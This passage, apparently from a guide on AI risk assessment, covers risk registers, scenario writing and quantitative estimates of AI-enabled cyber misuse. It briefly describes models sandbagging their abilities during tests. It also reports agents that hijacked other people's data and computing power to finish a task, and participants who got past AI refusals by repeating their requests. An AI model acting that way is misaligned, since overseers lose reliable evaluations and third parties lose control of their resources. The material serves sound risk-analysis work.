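- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a route from the capability to severe harm;
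- measurable, meaning that tests can follow the capability closely enough to show how the danger is growing;
- severe, which the framework defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
- net new, meaning that people could not have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools they had before advanced AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that nobody can feasibly undo it.

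For the flaw-finding model, much depends on how the risk is described. An attack on one hospital would probably not be severe in OpenAI's sense, but an attack through software that thousands of hospitals share could be. Criminals hacked hospitals before advanced AI existed, so the risk is net new only if the model lets them do it on a larger scale, more cheaply, or with less skill.

In the April 2025 version, three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories, and a model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of them must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Research Categories cover areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, including nuclear and radiological risks and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI removed persuasion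 from the framework and now handles it through rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Measurability is the criterion most open to objection, because it depends on the state of the science as well as on the danger. Sandbagging, for example, is hard to measure because the model hides its abilities during tests, which also makes every other measurement less reliable. OpenAI studies such risks, but they do not trigger required safeguards as tracked risks do.

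The last criterion leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as lost skills or falling trust in the news, unless it is irreversible. Harm that consists of many small events is also easy to miss. A million minor frauds can do as much damage as one disaster, but a reviewer who assesses each fraud separately will rate none of them severe. Regulators may require a different selection of risks. For example, a developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice has to assess harmful manipulation even if its own criteria leave it out.

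A developer can reasonably use criteria like these to decide which risks get the most attention, but should not use them to decide which risks are listed in the register. For each risk that the developer does not track, the register should show which criterion the risk failed, because the next step depends on it. If nobody can measure the risk yet, the developer should fund research. If the risk is real but less severe, ordinary product controls may be enough. If existing tools would do the same harm, someone should check again when the next model is ready.

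### The UK's national registers

A government's register covers harm to everyone in the country, unlike the register of a company that counts only its own losses. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios but leaves out some highly sensitive risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

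For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half of the population falls ill with symptoms. Planning for an average case would leave hospitals short of beds, while planning for the most extreme case imaginable would justify almost unlimited spending.

The approach has two weaknesses. First, a scenario can be severe enough but describe the wrong kind of event. Before Covid-19, the government had based its pandemic scenario on influenza. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes how the government has since broadened its approach to pandemics to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. Second, the approach excludes extremes, so the most drastic warnings about AI, such as human extinction, would probably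 never enter the register. The government partly makes up for such gaps by preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

A lead department owns and rates each risk, and expert panels with independent chairs review the result. The impact score runs from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic") and depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the environment. The likelihood score covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for malicious acts, because threats from people change faster. The UK toolkit for AI projects gives no period for its probabilities, so teams using it have to choose one.

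The two scales also attach very different probabilities to the same numbers.

| Likelihood score | AI project in a department (toolkit) | National risk (register) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 5–20% | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 20–50% | 1–5% |
| 4 | 50–80% | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 80% | Above 25% |

A 3% chance of disaster scores 1 ("rare") on the project scale and 3 on the national scale. A developer that rates severe misuse on an ordinary project scale will put nearly all of its worst risks in the lowest row, so the national scale suits those risks better.

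The UK treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, which means a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response. AI affects the register through its entries for other risks. For example, the government notes that AI makes cyberattacks faster and lets less skilled people launch them. At each update, the officials responsible for a risk have to give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse.

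The UK government covers 26 chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. Its entry on AI focuses on the most capable general-purpose models. Officials describe the current evidence, who is vulnerable, some mitigations and possible futures, and link AI to acute risks such as chemical and biological attacks. They give no probability because, they argue, probabilistic methods work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. That reasoning is fair for job losses or bias, but it fits poorly with a sudden AI failure, for which emergency planners would need a worst case and a likelihood, as they do for a flood.

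In February 2026 the Cabinet Office was asked in Parliament whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He pointed to the chronic analysis and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which he wrote covers the full range of AI risks to the UK, including loss of control. He did not mention that register's ratings, owners or review dates. A DSIT minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), answered a related question about how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. The reply, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, lists research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million in funding for alignment projects, but no plan for responding to such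 an event. Research of this kind may make loss of control less likely, but it does not settle which department would do what if it happened.

It is also unclear who now owns the AI register. The House of Lords Library records that DSIT set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to coordinate work on AI risks across government. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the new government has since decided to disband DSIT and create a business department with responsibility for science. By September 2026 the minister for AI sat in both that department and the Cabinet Office. The government's AI toolkit, published the same month, encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the DSIT team.

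### The American assessment

The United States looks further ahead and updates its assessment less often. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks with other departments and report to Congress every ten years. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

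The law requires expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. It also requires estimates for each of the most worrying threats, where these are feasible and credible, and a full list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones. The British register deliberately leaves out unlikely extremes, so the two governments would treat a very improbable AI catastrophe differently. The report must also explain the assessment's limitations and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. Unlike the British system, the law does not require the report to name an owner for each threat.

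Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the first assessment from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy institute, runs for the department. RAND (2024) covered six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The next report is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is short enough for asteroids but far too long for AI, because models change several times a year.

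### Signs of a bad register

Stale ratings are the easiest sign of a neglected register to spot. A reader can compare the date of each rating with the date of the latest model release, and check whether the change log shows any risk moving up, moving down or leaving the list. If risks are only ever added, probably nobody is reviewing the register. Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, reported that the British government added seven risks to its register in July 2026, including a category based on lessons from the worldwide IT failure of July 2024. The government also removed disruption to Russian gas supplies, because the UK had reduced its dependence on them.

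A missing owner can be harder to notice because the field may still contain a name. Neither "the safety team" nor a department that no longer exists counts as an owner. If the field names a person, a reader can ask them what they would do if the indicator doubled next week, and whether they would need anyone else's permission to do it.

A single row for a whole domain, such as "cyber: high", is another bad sign. Nobody can choose a control or an indicator for all of cyber at once, and a single rating hides the difference between a criminal who wants a ransom and a state that wants to cut off electricity. OpenAI's Tracked Categories are domains of this size, so they work as headings in a register, with specific risks listed under them.

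A company that counts impact only in its own losses may have a long, tidy register that understates harm to outsiders. To check, it can take one such harm, such as the attack on the hospital, and score it as if nobody would ever trace it back to the company. If the score is 1, the register covers only risks to the business, and the company still needs one for risks to the people its model could harm.

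## Writing the scenarios that lead to harm

A risk register entry lists the source of a risk and the event that might follow, but rarely how one leads to the other. Companies and governments write scenarios to explain that connection. The word "scenario" covers two practices, and an organisation can do one while believing it has done the other. Exploratory scenarios describe several different futures to check whether a plan would work in each. Causal scenarios trace one path from a source of risk to a specific harm, so that someone can judge how likely the path is and where to block it. The term "risk scenario" normally means the causal kind.

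### Testing a plan against several futures

An exploratory exercise starts with the drivers of change, the forces that will shape the future. Planners treat the fairly predictable ones as background to every scenario and concentrate on the critical uncertainties, which are important but hard to predict. They combine different outcomes of these uncertainties into a few contrasting worlds, check that each world makes sense, and describe what it would be like. Then they ask what would make a plan, such as a budget or a proposed law, fail in each world, without having to decide which world is most likely.

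Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, adds numbers to this approach. Analysts look for a plan with acceptable results across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the future they expect. In an invented example, a health department can buy an AI service on a ten-year contract or on a contract renewed every year. The table gives each option's total cost over ten years, in millions of pounds.

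| Future (all figures invented) | Ten-year contract | Yearly renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stay level | 50 | 60 |
| Prices fall quickly | 50 | 25 |
| The supplier withdraws the service | 90 | 70 |

An analyst who gives the first future an 80% chance and the others 10% each would expect the ten-year contract to cost £54 million and yearly renewal £57.5 million, and choose the contract. An analyst who doesn't trust those percentages can compare regret, which is the difference between the cost of a choice and the cost of the best choice in the same future. The department's largest possible regret is £25 million with the ten-year contract, if prices fall, and £10 million with yearly renewal, if prices stay level. Yearly renewal is the more robust choice, although it costs more in the future the first analyst thinks most likely.

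In a full exercise, analysts run a computer model through thousands of futures, find the conditions in which the plan fails, revise the plan and run the model again. The method does not need agreed probabilities, but analysts still have to choose the range of futures and build the model. A plan can look robust only because they left out the futures in which it would fail.

### The UK government's AI futures

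The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) drew on more than 70 experts. The team grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and the geopolitical context. It gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those that did not fit together, leaving 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than investors hoped. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers release highly autonomous systems in the late 2020s, and both accidents and attacks follow. The scenarios include no new action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy and see what it would change.

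Departments have since used the scenarios to test their policies, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which replaced the scenarios with five new ones. The new edition describes how the Department of Health and Social Care took advanced AI as given and studied how the health and care system would use it and who would gain. The department kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future, and compared their effects on patients, staff, equity, and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check that the results were credible. Because it dropped the two slower futures, however, it could not test what would happen to a plan that relies on savings from AI if those savings arrived late.

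Scenarios are not predictions, and the office gives no likelihoods, so a scenario that fails to occur does not prove the exercise wrong. A fairer test is whether the range fitted what did happen, and its lower end was too low. The first set's low extreme for capability in 2030 was a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight. The 2026 edition reports figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. These tasks grew from about 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI had therefore passed the low extreme four years early. In the new set, even the lowest capability score assumes systems well beyond those of 2026.

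Some of the scenarios' content proved more accurate than their dates. In the first set, a few large companies stay at or near the frontier, as they have. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" included agents that hijack other people's data and computing power to finish a task. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 was similar, but it came earlier than in the scenario, and the agents belonged to OpenAI. The scenario's agents came from open-source developers, so a department that had prepared only for that scenario would have been watching the wrong group.

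The office had warned that parts of the first set might soon be out of date. It wrote the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and did not publish them until April 2025. It deliberately left out any largely favourable future, but the 2026 edition adds one, "Augmented Growth", in which AI is highly capable, most people keep their jobs and countries agree on safety standards. Leaving out such a future was a weakness, because a policy that works only when things go badly can waste money or block benefits when they go well.

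The developer of the flaw-finding model could use the same method on its release plan, for example by asking whether the plan would still make sense if a rival published the weights of an equally good model, or if software suppliers began fixing flaws much faster. The answers would make the plan less fragile, but they would not show how criminals might use the model or how likely the criminals are to succeed.

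### Drawing the path from source to harm

Engineers usually draw causal scenarios as diagrams, and three kinds are common. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. For the warehouse, the engineer writes "fire destroys the building" at the top. This requires both a serious fire and a sprinkler failure, so an AND gate joins them. The fire could start in a forklift charger or through arson, so an OR gate joins those. The engineer continues until people can count or test every item at the bottom, such as how often chargers fail. If the cause of the fire does not also disable the sprinklers, the chances under the AND gate multiply, so sprinklers that fail one time in ten cut the chance of a destructive fire to a tenth.

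An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, such as a charger catching fire. The path splits on whether the alarm sounds, whether the sprinklers work and whether the fire brigade arrives in time. Each branch ends in an outcome, from a scorched wall to the loss of the whole building. Event trees are better than fault trees for showing how the same accident can end well or badly, but worse for finding its causes.

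A bow-tie diagram combines the two. The event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers marked along the lines between them. For the flaw-finding model, the central event might be that a criminal group learns of a serious flaw before the software's supplier has repaired it. The barriers on the left, such as customer vetting, refusals and monitoring, belong mostly to the developer. Those on the right, such as quick repairs and good backups, belong to suppliers and small firms that may never have heard of the model. The diagram shows how much of the protection depends on people the developer does not control. A simple bow-tie has no gates, though, so it cannot show how the chances combine.

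Engineers designed these diagrams for machines with known parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an assessor can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network this way, and its behaviour can change with further training or a new release. An AI system, or a criminal using one, may also find a route to harm that nobody drew. The trees remain useful as a record of the routes people have thought of.

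### Choosing which scenarios to write

A developer could write thousands of causal scenarios but has time for perhaps a dozen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), published by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, offers a way to choose. It describes each scenario by its actor, target and vector (the method of attack). For cyberattacks, the actors range from hobbyists to the most capable states, the targets come from government lists of critical sectors, such as finance and healthcare, and the vectors come from a study of real incidents. Crossing the three lists gives 560 combinations.

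The team then narrows down the scenarios. It favours those that represent a type of actor and have been common in the past, and drops implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. It also makes sure that the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI could help an attacker: by adding skill, allowing more attempts, or making something possible that wasn't before. Outside experts check the choices.

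The grid is useful because it makes the team consider dull combinations as well as dramatic ones and lets readers ask why a square is empty. It suits deliberate attacks best. Murray and colleagues do not claim their method works for slow, diffuse harms such as job losses.

Wisakanto and colleagues start with four features of an AI system and its surroundings: what it can do, what it knows, what access and tools it has, and which parts of life it could affect. In a "bottleneck" analysis, the assessor imagines one of these at the highest level plausible for the system, holds the others fixed, and asks which new harms become possible and at what level. For example, a model's planning ability might rise while its access stays the same. Next, the assessor considers harm from the system succeeding at something people do not want as well as harm from its mistakes, and then combines the features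 in pairs. A model that reasons well, knows a lot about computer security and has privileged access to a network could plan an attack that none of these features would allow alone.

The assessor then works both forwards from a capability and backwards from a harm. Working forwards, for example with an event tree, can uncover harms that nobody has seen yet. Working backwards, with a fault tree, keeps the analysis tied to things people care about and can reveal causes that the forward analysis missed.

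Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every harm, and they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues object that the result is a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". A developer can reasonably use the broad method to find candidate scenarios, then the grid to choose which to write out in full. The grid should not come first, because it covers only the actors, targets and methods on its lists.

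### A scenario for the flaw-finding model

In the invented example, the developer writes a scenario in which criminal groups use the model to find flaws in small firms' software. The table breaks the scenario into eight named steps so that each can later be given a number.

| Step | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Some criminal groups decide to use the model against small firms | Better defences or police action make the crime less attractive |
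| Attempts | Each group runs a number of campaigns a year | The cost of using the model, and limits on use |
| Access | A group gets to use the model | Customer vetting |
| Help | The model assists the group despite its safeguards | Refusals, monitoring and bans |
| Discovery | With that help, the group finds a serious flaw in a product that small firms use | The supplier has already found and repaired it |
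| Exposure | Some firms are still running the flawed version when the group attacks | Quick repairs and automatic updates |
| Intrusion | The group gets into those firms' systems | The firms' other defences |
| Loss | The firms and their customers lose money, data or days of trading | Backups and a recovery plan |

"Groups" and "Attempts" are counts, "Loss" is an amount, and the five steps between them are probabilities, each given that the earlier steps have happened. An attempt is one campaign against one software product, however many firms use it, and "Loss" is the total for all the firms that a campaign hits. Without these definitions, one expert might estimate the loss to one firm and another the loss to ten thousand.

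The developer also has to fill in the steps for a world without the model, because criminals already attack small firms and have other tools. The model might change "Discovery" a great deal and "Intrusion" hardly at all. If a group that fails at "Access" or "Help" can turn to another developer's model, the safeguards prevent less harm than the table suggests.

The scenario can include the benefit to defenders, which had no obvious place in the register. If suppliers use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals find them, the chances at "Discovery" and "Exposure" fall. They could also rise if a large number of reports slows repairs.

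Deciding how finely to divide the steps takes judgement. Murray and colleagues keep dividing until an expert can estimate each step, but they leave out anything the attack doesn't need in order to succeed and avoid counting the same obstacle twice. They stop sooner when good data exist on the outcome of a whole step. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show more clearly where a safeguard would help. But an expert who estimates whether a group will get in can consider every route they know of, including ones nobody has written down. If the team asks only about three specific routes, the estimate leaves out the others. Different experts may also picture different attacks at each small step, so the combined scenario may not describe any attack that could really happen.

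### How scenarios mislead

People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare statement, although each added detail can only make the story less probable. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break in relations could come about.

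A developer can make the same mistake. An attack that closes a hospital is easy to imagine and remember, while thousands of small firms losing a few days' trade each would probably not make the news. If the hospital scenario runs to ten pages and the small firms get one line, managers may design every safeguard around the hospital, even if the small firms together would lose more. The developer can guard against this by choosing its scenarios from a grid before anyone writes the stories, and by describing each one at the same length and level of detail.

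Relying on past incidents causes the opposite problem. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have been common, so it could miss a new kind of attacker, such as an AI agent, using a new method on a new target. They think this is defensible because their estimates look only a year ahead. But AI can change a lot in a year, so a developer should include a few scenarios with no precedent.

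Scenarios can also leave out interactions. Multiplying the steps together gives the right answer only if each estimate takes proper account of the others, and one event often changes several steps at once. For example, if someone steals a copy of the flaw-finding model, "Access" and "Help" both stop being obstacles, so the theft needs its own scenario. More groups are also likely to join in once the first ones succeed, but Murray and colleagues do not yet model this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Interactions between separate scenarios can be missed too. A register might list overworked software maintainers and attacks on small firms as two moderate risks, although the maintainers' backlog would make the attacks more damaging.

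Missing branches are the hardest failure to spot, because a neat tree looks finished. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree for a car that will not start. They removed several major branches from some copies and asked people to estimate how often the trouble would lie in "all other problems". People who saw the shortened tree gave a higher estimate, but the increase was much smaller than the share of failures the missing branches covered. Experienced mechanics made the same error.

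The calculation can also hide missing routes to harm. Models of this kind usually include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has drawn. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they do not claim to have found every route. Their result therefore covers only the routes in the model, and a reader who takes it for the total risk will underestimate the danger. The simplest remedy is to add a branch for "other routes" and require whoever sets its size to justify it.

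People who judge a risk without a written scenario make the same errors, but nobody can see them. A critic can do little with "the risk of cyber misuse is moderate". With the table, a security expert can accept seven steps and argue that small firms install security updates much more slowly than the developer assumes. In a small test, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly altering three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer in one field is thin evidence, but the test shows that someone with the right knowledge can catch a bad step.

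The test did not show whether the expert would have noticed a missing step, and the car experiment suggests that many people would not. As with the register, reviewers should therefore write down how they think the harm could happen before they see the developer's version, then check its steps one by one. Any route in a reviewer's notes that is missing from the developer's tree is a gap. If reviewers never find one, the developer should check whether they all have the same background as the people who drew the tree.

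## Estimating how likely the harm is and how large

Once a scenario has named steps, the developer can put a number on each one and work out how much harm to expect in a year. For a crime that many people attempt many times, such as attacks on small firms, four numbers are enough:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In the scenario for the flaw-finding model, the chance of success is the product of the five probabilities from "Access" to "Intrusion". "Expected" means the average over many imagined years, so the harm in any one year could be much higher or lower.

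### How modest rises multiply

The developer estimates each number twice, once for a world without the model (the baseline) and once for a world with it. Every figure in this table is invented.

| | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
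| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| Successful attacks per year | 40 | 135 | × 3.4 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $81 million | × 4 |

The model quadruples the expected harm, adding $61 million a year, although none of the four inputs rises by more than half.

A rise in the number of groups alone would bring the yearly harm to $30 million, as would a rise in attempts alone or in the chance of success alone. A rise in damage alone would bring it to $24 million. Added together, these four separate rises account for only $34 million of the increase. The other $27 million comes from their combination, because the extra groups make extra attempts, more of the attempts succeed, and each success does more damage. A developer that tests only whether its model makes an attack more likely to succeed would estimate the harm at $30 million and miss most of the increase.

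The formula also gives a rough estimate of a safeguard's value. If limits on use kept each group at 10 attempts a year, the expected harm with the model would be $54 million instead of $81 million.

The $81 million is an inherent risk, calculated as if criminals could use everything the model can do and the "Access" and "Help" steps always succeeded. The 3% is the product of the probabilities of the three remaining steps. For instance, a 15% chance of finding a flaw, a 50% chance that firms are still running the flawed version and a 40% chance of getting in give 3%. If the groups had only a 10% chance of finding a flaw without the model, and the other two probabilities stayed the same, the product would be the baseline's 2%.

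### A baseline from real data

SaferAI published a method built on this formula in December 2025. In it, Murray and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into numbers that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those numbers for a world without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that show how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if criminals had a model with a given score.
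6. Combine the estimates into a range for the yearly harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In one, which is close to the developer's scenario, gangs of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

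For a world without AI, the team estimates that 10 such gangs each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $800,000, for a total of about $102 million a year. The team calculates the 6.4% by multiplying together the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the things attackers try to do, such as getting in, gaining more privileges and spreading through a network.

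Setting a baseline takes a lot of judgement. The damage figure, for example, consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom. The ransom part is small because the team assumes that only 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000. One security firm put the average payment at about $550,000 and another at $3.9 million, though they covered different groups of victims in different years. Attackers publish little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so nobody has a full count of attempts.

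The team therefore checked its result against other information. The estimates imply ransom income of about $2.1 million a year for each gang, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible for skilled criminals. Scaled up to everyone the team thinks works in this trade, the income is about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million in ransom payments that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. A check like this would catch an error of a factor of a hundred but not a factor of two.

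Estimates for cybercrime as a whole vary far more. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, compares 27 estimates ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, some of them from security companies that benefit from high figures. GovAI puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. It based this estimate mainly on surveys of victims, which do not depend on people reporting crimes to the police.

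The developer should also record which AI tools its baseline assumes criminals already have. In SaferAI's baseline they have none that help, and most of the data come from before criminals used AI widely. Comparing against that baseline measures the harm added by AI as a whole, but the developer wants to know how much one more model would add when criminals may already be using other companies' models. If those models have already raised the harm above $20 million, the new model adds less than $61 million.

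### Asking experts what AI would change

There are no good records of how AI changes each stage of an attack, so the SaferAI team asked experts to infer it from results on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing models. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them.

For each stage of the attack, the experts estimated the chance that a gang with full use of a model would get through, assuming that a particular task was the hardest one the model could reliably solve. Under the same assumption, they estimated how many gangs there would be and how many attacks each would make. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a curve from test score to risk. When a new model comes out, the team can look up its score on the curve without going back to the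 experts.

The team collected the answers using a modified Delphi procedure with two rounds. In the first round, the experts worked alone. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay between those two, and their reasons. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion of where the experts differed, and afterwards each expert gave a final set of estimates. Because everyone commits to a number before the meeting, a confident speaker has less influence over the group. Thinking about the extremes as well as the best guess also tends to reduce overconfidence.

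Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates in each round for the small-firm scenario alone, over weeks or months. The team saved some effort by leaving out stages that attackers already get through at least 85% of the time, since AI could not raise those chances much.

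For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a substitute. They instructed it to answer as five different security specialists, such as someone who runs simulated attacks for large companies. One human expert checked all the values for implausible ones. The model also estimated the small-firm scenario, which allowed a comparison with the nine people's estimates.

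### Combining the estimates

The sixth step uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. In the SaferAI version, arrows run from the two benchmark scores to the number of gangs, the chance of getting through each stage and the damage. Those quantities determine the yearly harm. Entering a new score updates every number that depends on it.

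Because every input is a range, the estimate of yearly harm is also a range, which the team calculates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each input's range, choosing likely values more often, and multiplies them to get one possible estimate. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The flaw-finding example shows why simulation is better than multiplying the extremes. Suppose each of the four invented figures for the world with the model could be up to a third too high or too low. The yearly harm is $16 million, below the baseline, if all four are at their lowest and $256 million if all four are at their highest, but both results are improbable. If every value in each range is equally likely and the four errors are unrelated, about nine in ten simulated results fall between $40 million and $140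 million.

The errors may well be related, though, because an expert who overrates what AI can do will probably overestimate all four figures. If all four were always off by the same proportion, nine in ten results would fall between about $19 million and $231 million. The SaferAI simulation allows for related errors by taking all the values in each run from the same expert.

### What the cyber study found

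With the best AI available in October 2025, the expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for email fraud by amateurs, because the models could already write convincing personal messages and gather information about their recipients.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransom attacks on large firms, the estimated harm fell. The language model's stated reasons were that AI tools would slow down highly skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But part of the fall comes from the method. The baseline ranges included some very high values, and the language model often gave narrower ranges that left them out, which lowers the average. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

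The table gives some of the language model's estimates for ransom attacks on small firms. Each entry shows the most likely value, then the 5th to 95th percentile range where available.

| Quantity | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of spreading through the firm's network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
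| Chance of locking the firm's data | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Cost of recovery | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | $700,000 ($280,000–$1.8 million) | $760,000 ($380,000–$1.5 million) |

The most likely values move only a little, and the ranges are wide. The range for the number of gangs extends much further above the most likely value than below it, so the average, which the expected harm depends on, is well above 12.

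The human experts expected a larger effect than the language model did. The model's estimates of the chances of getting through each stage were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and the humans' estimate of the rise in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's. The team thinks the model may be underestimating total risk, which would affect the eight scenarios that no group of people estimated.

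None of the four factors accounted for most of the change across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues measure each factor's share with logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. By the same measure, the number of groups, the number of attempts and the chance of success each account for 29% of the rise in the flaw-finding example, and the damage accounts for 13%. The number of attempts was never the largest factor in the SaferAI scenarios, partly because more attacks are more likely to attract police attention.

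All these results describe models that are now far behind. The best BountyBench score the team used was 12.5%. The estimates for AI that solves every task come closer to describing current models, but the experts were most uncertain about them because they were judging abilities that nobody had yet seen.

### Tests, trials and incident reports

Benchmarks supply most of the evidence because they are cheap and repeatable and can rank many models on the same tasks. But their scores provide little evidence about some parts of a crime. The SaferAI team found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people or negotiating a ransom. It used Cybench scores to estimate the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that the benchmark's cryptography tasks give some idea of how well a gang could encrypt the data. Several of the experts found it hard to estimate the chance of payment from those scores.

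A controlled uplift study directly measures how AI affects people's performance by randomly assigning participants to work with or without it and comparing the results. The strongest such study for cyberattacks is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks from start to finish. About half of the participants could use leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5.

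AI's effect on whether participants completed a whole attack was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, so AI may have helped people get started more than it helped them finish. The AI refused requests from half of the participants who had access to it, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times.

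A result that could be due to chance does not show that AI had no effect. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting the hypothetical rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 attempts with the model and as many without it. No study of this kind has come near that size, yet the same rise increases the yearly harm in the flaw-finding example by half. Trials are therefore more useful for steps at which a fair share of people succeed, such as finding a known flaw, than for a whole attack that nearly always fails.

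Results from uplift trials also go out of date quickly. Four weeks after RAND published its trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges with newer AI. Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs by itself, was used with two models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions showed no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The study had no trial participants, so it gives no new uplift figure. But a developer that had used the RAND trial to argue that AI barely helps novices with the harder attacks would have had to withdraw that argument. The challenges also had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, which makes them easier than attacking a well-run company.

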